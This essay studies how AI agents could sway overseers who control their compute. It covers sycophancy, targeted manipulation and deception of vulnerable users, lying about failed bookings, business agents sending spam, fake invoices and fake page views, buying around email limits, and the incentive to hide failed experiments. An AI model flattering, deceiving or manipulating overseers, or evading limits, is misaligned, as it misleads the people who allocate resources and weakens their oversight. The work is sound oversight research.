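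Milgrom's remedy is to limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. Suppose two research agents are equally good and the company has 10,000 spare GPU-hours. Each agent would gain a lot by getting them, but the company hardly cares which one does, so it could toss a coin. Discretion is more useful when one agent has a promising method and the other is stuck.

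A rough calculation shows when a manager's discretion is better than a fixed rule. Suppose a manager allocates 50,000 GPU-hours among ten agents, and each uses a tenth of its share on demonstrations and messages meant to impress the manager. That leaves 45,000 hours for research. If the manager's choices make each remaining hour 5 percent more productive, the company gets the equivalent of 47,250 hours, less than the 50,000 it would get by dividing the hours equally. If the choices add 15 percent, the company gets the equivalent of 51,750 hours and should keep letting the manager decide. The break-even point is about 11 percent.

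In another 1988 article, Milgrom and Roberts compare three ways to discourage lobbying. An organisation can limit access to its decision-makers, change the criteria for decisions to favour people who do productive work, or offer financial incentives. In their model, an efficient organisation always tries the first two before it uses money. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, likewise finds that closed-door policies, flat incentives and rigid rules can be the best response to lobbying, though they would otherwise look inefficient.

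An AI agent can write a persuasive memo in seconds, while a human would lose an afternoon of other work. Lobbying by agents would waste little of their own time, but it could still take up much of the manager's and lead to bad decisions. The economic models also assume that employees care about the outcome, but training can teach an AI to lobby even if it doesn't.

### Why approval can favour agreement

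The best-studied example in AI is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants. They also found, in data on human preferences, that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

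Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn such a preference into a stronger habit. Suppose a model is answering a user who holds a false belief, and it agrees with the belief with probability p. Training for a learned reward r gives more weight to answers with a high reward. In an idealised form of this training, the weight is exp(βr), where β measures the optimisation pressure. If m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ that of the correcting ones, the new probability of agreement is

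p′ = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose the research agent's drafts endorse the manager's mistaken theory 20 percent of the time. If agreeing drafts have twice the weight of the others, training raises this to 33 percent. Four times the weight raises it to 50 percent, and sixteen times raises it to 80 percent. If the model never agrees with the false belief, this weighting leaves the rate at zero.

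The reward's bias toward agreement comes from the people who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues measure these people's bias as the average log-odds that they prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. When the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, its average reward favours agreement if and only if this number is positive.

This condition differs from whether agreeing answers win more often. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, a labeller chooses the agreeing answer over the correction with a probability of 60 percent. In the tenth, the correction is so convincing that the labeller chooses it with a probability of 99 percent. Agreement wins about 54 percent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so the average reward favours correction. A few decisive corrections can therefore outweigh many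 mild preferences for agreement. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can instead outweigh a higher average reward for corrections.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction of it. They took factual questions, added a mistaken suggestion from the user, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. When they scored the answers with public reward models, the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then used a reward model to pick the best of several ordinary answers. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

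Optimising for approval can therefore make a model more truthful when the judge rewards corrections, and in this test the reward favoured corrections more often than not. But the test used questions with known answers, and a manager who judges new research will probably find it harder to recognise a good correction.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If the conjecture is right, the research gate is more prone to the bias because the manager both chooses the questions and scores the reports.

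One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and it includes a derivation of the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement. This requires a reliable way to detect such answers during training. That is possible for trivia, but managers can't identify answers that agree with their own false theories if they don't know which theories are false.

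Training for approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected. Every model with further training, which includes imitating good answers as well as training on preferences, did so to some degree. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A manager who tests a result by expressing doubt may therefore learn little from whether the agent backs down.

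Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how humans perceive it. Some managers may find constant agreement irritating and rate the AI lower for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

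The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

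The decision to launch the model resembles a decision about whether to give an AI access to resources. The model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' vague doubts and launched the model.

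Users' approval in the trial was weak evidence, because similar ratings had helped train the model. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and a trial based on ratings will then favour that model. The expert testers were useful partly because they judged the model differently. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns, even when the trial results look good.

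This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The failure became obvious within days, when all users had access to the model. A research manager who is the only person reading an agent's messages might take much longer to notice a similar failure.

### Singling out people who are easy to manipulate

An average rating can hide differences in how an agent treats people. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used four settings, including therapy chatbot conversations and travel booking requests.

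In the therapy setting, some simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users rated it this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The original descriptions called these users gullible or dependent, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions left this out.

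Such targeting is easy to miss, because a small random audit may include none of the affected conversations. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as before training.

The booking setting shows how an agent can change what a user wants. The booking tool always failed, and users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to talk users out of the trip. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often discouraged users from travelling. A research agent could similarly persuade the manager that a failed project had never been worth pursuing.

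Mixing in ordinary safety training did not help much either, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. In the therapy setting, it improved the models' scores on standard tests without greatly reducing the harmful behaviour. In their written reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though they often appeared willing to deceive the user for that purpose.

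The main weakness of this work is that Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users. Their results show that this kind of training can find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists. The share of research managers who are vulnerable is unknown, but in a company with 50 managers, just one would be 2 percent.

### When persuasion brings in real money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the last experiment, participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

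The canvassers raised donations by an average of about 7 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI by about 21 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

The other experiments measured changes in political opinions. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but the AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. Coaching the debaters with a tool built around the AI did not close the gap. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, which suggests that length and speed help explain why AI does so well.

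The limit cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the change in opinion correlated closely with the number of claims, more so than with the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

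These results support the economists' advice to limit access to decision-makers. A manager who accepts unlimited messages from the agent gives it the conditions in which AI was most persuasive. Expertise may help a little, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered a later survey, the AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. A manager who talks to the agent just before setting the grant therefore makes the decision when the agent's influence is greatest. Monthly contact might also renew the effect before it fades, though the experiments did not test this.

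The donation experiment shows that an AI can change the judgment that decides whether money is given, but the sums were small and the participants had never met the persuader. A manager with a large budget is accountable for the result and may be more careful. The experiment is not an example of a Goodhart effect, because it did not measure whether the extra donations did more good than participants' other uses of the money, and the AI was instructed to raise funds.

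### If the overseer sees only the finished work

The manager could avoid much of this by scoring the reports without exchanging any messages with the agent. The agent could then no longer use messages to sway the manager's opinion or build a friendly relationship. It would also find it harder to target the manager's particular weaknesses. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters generally share.

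In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training the model led human judges to accept more wrong answers and programs, even though the judges saw only the finished work. Selection among drafts will also favour reports that flatter the manager by confirming a favourite theory, if the manager tends to score such reports highly.

The agent can also learn about a manager it never talks to. The manager's instructions may reveal what the manager believes, for example by asking the agent to "confirm that larger batches caused the slowdown", and the agent can learn more from the scores each month. Over a year, the chain through the manager's opinion returns to the diagram, because the March report affects how much the manager trusts the April one. The company could have one person write the instructions and a changing group of others score the reports. This would make it harder for the agent to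 target any one scorer, and it might reduce the bias towards agreement that Shapira and colleagues expect when the same person does both.

A ban on messages does not limit the amount of persuasion in a report. A sixty-page report can easily contain more than the 37 claims the AI fitted into a conversation, so the company should probably limit its length too. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations, so a limit on written reports might have a smaller effect.

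Stopping communication between the manager and the agent also does not protect the scoring system. An agent that can edit the spreadsheet that controls the grants could still raise its recorded score.

A manager who avoids talking to the agent can also miss information. A report may omit a failed replication, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. The manager could send such questions through a colleague and accept only short answers with the original logs attached. The agent would then have little room for charm or argument, but the manager would miss any useful explanation that didn't fit the format.

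## When approval pays for the means to win more approval

Limiting messages to the manager won't remove every bias from the scores. Suppose the manager still slightly overrates one style of report. If the agents competed only for scores, that bias would do about the same damage every month. But when scores determine access to GPU-hours, the favoured agent uses the hours it wins to produce more reports in that style, which win it more hours. The bias stays the same size but affects a growing share of the company's research.

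### How a small bias compounds

The simplest form of the loop is

next budget = present budget × f(judged value)

where f is an increasing function. A company can end up with this rule without choosing it. If the manager judges the whole month's output and grants hours in proportion, an agent with twice the hours produces roughly twice the output and gets roughly twice the next grant.

Suppose two agents share 20,000 GPU-hours a month and start with 10,000 each. The sound agent's work is worth 1.0 per unit of compute, and the manager judges it correctly. The polished agent's work is worth 0.8, but the manager judges it to be worth 1.1. Each month, the company multiplies each agent's budget by its judged value per unit, then scales both budgets so they still total 20,000. After n months, the polished agent's budget is 1.1ⁿ times the sound agent's.

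| Months | Polished agent's share | Average judged value | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 72% | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 95% | 1.09 | 0.81 |

The manager sees ratings improve while the work gets worse, even though neither agent has changed what it does. Neither agent needs to want compute or know that a manager exists for this to happen. If the company instead ignored current budgets and divided the hours each month in proportion to judged value per unit, the polished agent would get 52 percent every month and average real value would stay just under 0.90.

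Random rating errors also compound, though more slowly than a constant bias. If two equally good agents have independent errors of about 10 percent each month, the ratio between their budgets after 30 months is typically about 2 to 1. A constant 10 percent advantage produces a ratio of 17 to 1.

### When the loop does no harm

Under this rule, the monthly change in average real value is

change in average V = Cov(V, J) / average J

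where the averages and the covariance give each agent a weight equal to its share of the compute. Biologists know this as a form of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. Average real value rises whenever higher-rated agents tend to do better work, even if some of the ratings are wrong.

That condition can hold at first and fail later. Suppose there is a third agent whose work is worth 0.5 and judged at 0.5, and all three start with equal budgets. The loop quickly takes compute away from the worst agent, so average real value rises from 0.77 to 0.87 in five months. After that, compute moves mostly from the sound agent to the polished one, and the average declines towards 0.80. The company still does better than with equal budgets, but an audit in the fifth month would have overstated the gate's long-term benefit.

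The loop can also be harmless when the ratings are biased, if extra hours improve the substance of the work faster than its appearance. Suppose each doubling of the polished agent's budget raises the real value of its work by 0.1 per unit, because it has time to repeat its experiments. In the two-agent example, average real value then stays close to 0.90, and a stronger effect would leave the company better off than it started. But if the polished agent uses its extra hours to test more drafts against the manager's taste, its rating rises and it takes over sooner. In the earlier effort-splitting model with harmful presentation, a larger grant lowered real value.

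A cap limits the loss without correcting the ratings. If no agent may hold more than 60 percent of the compute, the polished agent reaches the limit in the fifth month and average real value then stays at 0.88. But if the manager were right about the favoured agent and its work were really worth 1.2, the same cap would keep the average from rising above 1.12.

### What a bad rating costs an agent that wants compute

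Suppose an agent does want compute and can plan ahead, and a rating that is 10 percent too low cuts its monthly grant from 10,000 hours to 9,000. If each month's grant starts afresh, the agent loses 1,000 hours once. If budgets compound and the company doesn't correct the error, it loses 1,000 hours every month, or 24,000 over two years.

Higher stakes don't automatically favour deception, because the agent also has more to lose if the manager catches it. The incentive depends on how much worse it is to be caught than to fail honestly. Suppose an experiment has failed and the agent can either report this or hide it. If it hides the failure successfully, it keeps all its expected future hours. If the manager catches it, which happens with probability q, it loses them all. An honest report leaves it with a fraction g of those hours. An agent that cares only about its expected hours then does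 better by being honest when

q > 1 − g

If one bad report ends the agent's funding, g is zero, and the agent does better by hiding a failure whenever it has any chance of getting away with it. If the agent loses only a fifth of its future hours for an honest failure, it does better by reporting the failure once the manager catches more than 20 percent of attempts to hide one. Dependence on approval is therefore most dangerous when the company treats honest failure almost as harshly as cheating.

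Dependence also makes other sources of compute more attractive. An agent about to lose its funding gains more from using idle processors without permission or earning money elsewhere. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that to support itself, an agent must expect to earn enough to pay for tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, failed attempts and running the model. An agent that could support itself would have less reason to care about the manager's score. It would still depend on whoever hosts it, and Qu and colleagues treat the ability to copy itself to new hosts as a further stage. They regard such agents as a near-term possibility, but their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long.

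### Meeting cheap wants whatever the rating

One forum writer proposes almost the opposite of a resource gate. Developers would find out what an AI wants and give it whatever they can provide cheaply, unless they catch it undermining their control. They might add a small bonus for good work. An AI that wanted high scores, for example, would get nearly the maximum after every task, so it would have little to gain from faking results and a lot to lose by turning against its developers.

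The writer compares the AI to a hungry dog. The dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when there is food elsewhere. Withholding rewards should therefore work best for tasks people can check. For research they can't check, the writer hopes an AI whose wants are already met would give more weight to its other motives, which might include a real wish to help.

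The writer concedes several drawbacks. The AI might not try as hard, might hide what it wants, or might not believe that the developers will keep their promise. Training it to work harder might make it want more. Most seriously, it might have ambitious aims as well as easily satisfied ones, and meeting the easily satisfied ones would leave the ambitious ones with more influence over what it does. The writer also does not expect the approach to restrain AIs vastly more powerful than people.

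There is hardly any evidence yet on whether this works. The writer tried the approach on Claude Opus 4.6 in two conversations, and the model mostly denied having such wants.

Compute is also a doubtful candidate for this treatment because, as Carlsmith noted, granting resources can put dangerous options within an AI's reach.

The company could still borrow part of the idea by guaranteeing the research agent 8,000 of its 10,000 hours unless it cheats, and letting the rating decide the other 2,000. This sets g at 0.8 or more. A drawback of the guarantee is that most of the compute no longer moves towards better work. The guarantee also slows the loop. With two agents, guaranteeing each 40 percent of the compute is the same as capping each at 60 percent.

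### Simulated labour markets with reputations

The closest controlled experiments on this loop come from simulated markets. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents bid for freelance work. In each round, an agent either bids or trains a skill. Simulated clients choose mainly by reputation and price, giving reputation slightly more weight. Each finished job gets a performance score that updates the agent's public reputation, which affects its chances of winning later jobs.

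The market can become very unequal even if the agents have no strategy. Chiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents acting at random and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same and close to 1 when one gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types and a separate reputation for each. A research company could similarly keep separate ratings for different kinds of work, so that a good record in one field would not win an agent compute in all of them. Chiu and colleagues also found that letting agents take more jobs at once increases concentration.

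In another experiment, eight language models competed with two simple fixed rules for 100 rounds. The table shows five of the ten competitors.

| Competitor | Share of the market | Average reputation, out of 5 | Winning bid, as a share of the client's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% |
| Greedy (fixed rule) | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80% |
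| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86% |

Across all ten, market share and reputation correlate at only about 0.2. This doesn't necessarily mean the market failed, because clients also benefit from low prices, and GPT-OSS-120B won largely by bidding low.

In another test, Chiu and colleagues prompted some GPT-5 agents to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents won 14.3 percent of the market, compared with 9.7 percent for GPT-5 agents told only to reason step by step. Lower prices are less likely to explain this gain, because the strategic agents' winning bids were slightly higher. Their average reputation for quality was slightly lower (2.83 against 2.97), so better strategy won them more work without a better reputation.

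A measure of the clients' benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 when agents were paid according to their performance score instead of a flat fee. But Chiu and colleagues did not model manipulated feedback. The software generated the scores from each agent's hidden skill, so agents could not fake good work. Capacity was also fixed, so agents could not use their earnings to buy more of it. The experiments therefore test a feedback loop that runs through reputation, with scores that agents cannot manipulate. Linking compute to the ratings of a manager who can be fooled might have a very different effect.

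HKUDS's *ClawWork*, a software project with a public leaderboard, comes closer to charging agents for compute. Agents start with $10, pay for the text they process and generate, and choose each day between working and learning. Their simulated income from each task is a quality score multiplied by the estimated hours and a typical wage for the occupation. GPT-5.2 assigns the quality scores.

The top agent in one published leaderboard had a balance of $19,916 and an average quality score of 61.6 percent. The agent with the highest quality score, 66.8 percent, came fifth with $10,877, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came second with a score of 43.3 percent. Across the seven agents listed, balance and quality have a correlation of about 0.4, which is too weak to mean much with so few agents. The quality scores are also judgments by another AI model.

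HKUDS advertises "extreme economic pressure", but all seven agents spent less than 1 percent of their income. An average task is worth about $259 at full quality, so one decent result would pay for much more work. The leaderboard therefore provides little evidence of how agents behave when they may run out of money.

*EcoGym* (2026) includes a simulated freelance economy in which an agent's run ends if its money or energy runs out or its stress gets too high. An AI judge scores the work, and it agreed with human labels 87 percent of the time. Both the judge and the human annotators could see a reference answer, which a research manager doesn't have. The 13 percent of cases where they disagreed could still matter when approval brings resources that help an agent win more approval, if the errors consistently favoured one kind of agent.

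### Agents with real bills

In tests with real money, agents have mostly failed to earn anything, so the tests provide little evidence about what happens when agents can use their earnings to win more approval. The tests are also an imperfect model of human control over an AI's access to resources, because customers decide the agent's income and no manager controls the whole budget.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a simple health app for 24 hours with $350. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions warned that the company would close permanently if revenue and users did not grow significantly, and that unspent money would count for nothing. The agent gained no revenue and raised the number of users from 61 to 66. Bottleneck Labs reports that the agent lied and sent spam, and the headline of the Chinese report accuses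 it of buying fake users. The threat of closure may have encouraged this behaviour, but the test had no comparison run without it.

The company then gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents earned no revenue, sent 2,797 spam emails and issued $12,431 in invoices for work that nobody had ordered. They used about $2,800 of computation, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time.

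An agent with money can buy its way around a limit. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), Qwen 3.8 reached its email limit, bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages. When that service blocked it, Qwen sent strangers 50 invoices through a payment company. An overseer who mistook invoices for sales would have given this agent the largest budget. Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views, which would have deceived an overseer who counted visitors.

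These cases make income alone a poor basis for a grant. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separates economic success from safety, since an agent can be very effective at raising revenue by unsafe means. The benchmark tests whether agents break rules on matters such as fairness and data use while pursuing an economic goal.

Profit can mislead an overseer even when nobody cheats. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invented businesses and tried to earn real profits. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and a ban on unsolicited messages. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing. Allocating the next round of money by profit would have favoured the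 model with no customers. The test may have been too short, since a new business often loses money before it finds buyers.

Agents that have to make money may also keep trying to please people. Andon Labs reported in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its deployed business agents regularly put pleasing customers before profitability. None made a meaningful profit, despite frequent help from staff. Newer models may manage money better than these 2025 ones, but the finding suggests that a budget does not automatically override habits an agent acquired in training.

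Good work does not guarantee an income when there are few buyers. In the funding request *can an ai agent pay for itself*, one builder describes giving an agent 21.5 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar per unit, and telling it to cover its own costs. After a month it had earned 1.11 USDC, while the builder estimated that its server cost about $10 a day. Yet none of its 50 entries for paid public tasks had been rejected, and two had come first. The builder also counted 15,155 listings on a network where agents sell services to one another. The median listing earned two cents a month. This evidence comes from one agent and one operator, who was asking for money to continue the project.

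Accounts that agents publish about themselves are even weaker evidence, partly because an agent looking for readers or customers gains from telling a dramatic story about its own survival. In *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, samiopenlife claims $50 of income against $2,370 of costs, and blames blocked accounts, rejected bids and a lack of demand. In *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent*, kai-agent-free (2026) reports no revenue after being told to cover its costs or eventually shut down. Dutch AI Agency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (2026) describes agents that share a wallet and stop when it is empty. Anyone can look up the wallet's balance, but that doesn't confirm what the agents say they did or why.

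## Judging work that exceeds the overseer's ability

The agents in those business tests left accounts that a person could read, but the research agent may produce work that its manager cannot judge. Suppose it submits a 90-page argument that a new training method will never become unstable, and asks for 10,000 GPU-hours to build on it. The manager doesn't know the mathematics, so a decision to grant the hours would rest on how convincing the argument seems. Refusing them would waste the work if the argument is right.

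Suppose a sound report of this kind is worth $100,000 to the company and an unsound one costs it $50,000. If 60 percent are sound, a manager who approves every report gains an average of $40,000 from each. Approving them all is better than refusing them all as long as more than a third are sound. But agents that learn what impresses the manager may lower the share of sound reports. If it falls to 25 percent, approving everything loses an average of $12,500 per report, so the manager should refuse them all.

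An imperfect check can recover some of the value. If it stops 50 percent of the unsound reports and wrongly stops 10 percent of the sound ones, the manager gains an average of $3,750 per report even when only 25 percent are sound. But if the agents adapt until the check stops only 40 percent of the unsound reports, the average gain falls to zero. Scalable oversight is the search for such checks, which should let a weaker evaluator supervise work it could not judge unaided.

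### When checking is easier than producing

Scalable oversight relies on the hope that much work is easier to check than to do. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take longer than anyone is willing to wait, but multiplying them to check the answer is almost instant. The hope is reasonable when people can state in advance what counts as success and the work comes with evidence short enough to inspect. A proof in a formal language meets both conditions. So does a faster program with good tests, although the tests can't show whether it works in cases they leave out.

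Claims that something doesn't exist are much harder to check. One working attack proves that a system has a security flaw, but to confirm that it has none, the manager would have to search as thoroughly as an attacker.

Even in mathematics, checking a solution can require solving the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that a judge may find a mistake in a solution and still have to decide whether its final answer is right. The judge then has to work out the answer independently.

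Strategy, the choice of a research direction, and long-term effects are the hardest to check. If the agent recommends dropping one line of research for another, the company will see only the results of the line it chooses. To judge the recommendation, the manager must forecast the results of both lines, which takes much the same skill as making the recommendation.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

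On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

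Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had such proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten results in a smaller OpenAI release in August had complete Lean proofs.

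The results without Lean proofs are hard to judge. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. Hardly anyone had had time to read the papers, so three withdrawals out of 722 don't show that the error rate is low. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

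People check results more slowly than the model produces them. An expert who needed two working days for each family of results would take about three years to review all 372.

A Lean proof removes most of this work, but it shows only that a formal statement follows from formal definitions and assumptions. People still have to decide whether the statement means what the paper's title suggests, whether the result is new and whether anybody needs it. OpenAI staff misjudged novelty in October 2025, when a manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The mathematician who runs a website about these problems explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing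 papers he had missed, which was useful but much less than the announcement claimed.

A correct proof can also be of little use if nobody can understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Others were much more positive, including Michael Douglas of Harvard University, who told reporters that the release began a new era for mathematics. Part of the disagreement is about what mathematics is for. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject.

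Suppose the company granted the research agent 1,000 GPU-hours for every theorem with a Lean proof. The agent could produce thousands of correct theorems that nobody wanted. If the company counted only false proofs as gaming, it would measure a gaming rate of zero while still granting GPU-hours for worthless work.

### When the original authors judge the work

Most AI research can't be checked by a computer the way a Lean proof can. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do such research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls and further credit for experiments to write a paper good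 enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The results were then reviewed by researchers who had written the original papers and so were unusually well qualified to judge them.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected to poorly motivated experiments, conclusions that didn't follow and dense writing. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could be useful. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their model credit unused.

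A research manager who saw only the quantity of competent engineering might have granted these agents more hours. The reviewers could judge the work better because they had spent months on the same questions, but few companies will have a reviewer with that experience for every report. Ordinary expert review is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees assessed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

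The test covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, but newer models might do better.

The agents also had to obtain reviews from AI systems. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later identified. But it mixed the fatal faults with minor complaints, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. An outside AI reviewer was more generous about early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. The test cannot show whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised bad work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

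### AI critics

When an AI critic looks for errors in the research agent's report, the manager only has to recognise an error once it has been pointed out. The critic, a second model, states exactly where each error is. For instance, it might claim that the baseline in the March report ran with half the batch size of the new method. The manager opens the two configuration files, checks the claim and then scores the report.

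*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In one of the two conditions, a critic of the same strength as that model agreed or disagreed. The weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct.

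The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work much less often once a critic had commented, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, before anyone relies on a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could easily run both tests on its manager using old reports whose faults it already knows.

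One critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so using critics takes fairly little computation. Earlier studies summarised by Elasky and colleagues found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. They also found that critics sometimes invented problems, and that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise. It is therefore unclear whether critics will keep up with agents of the same generation.

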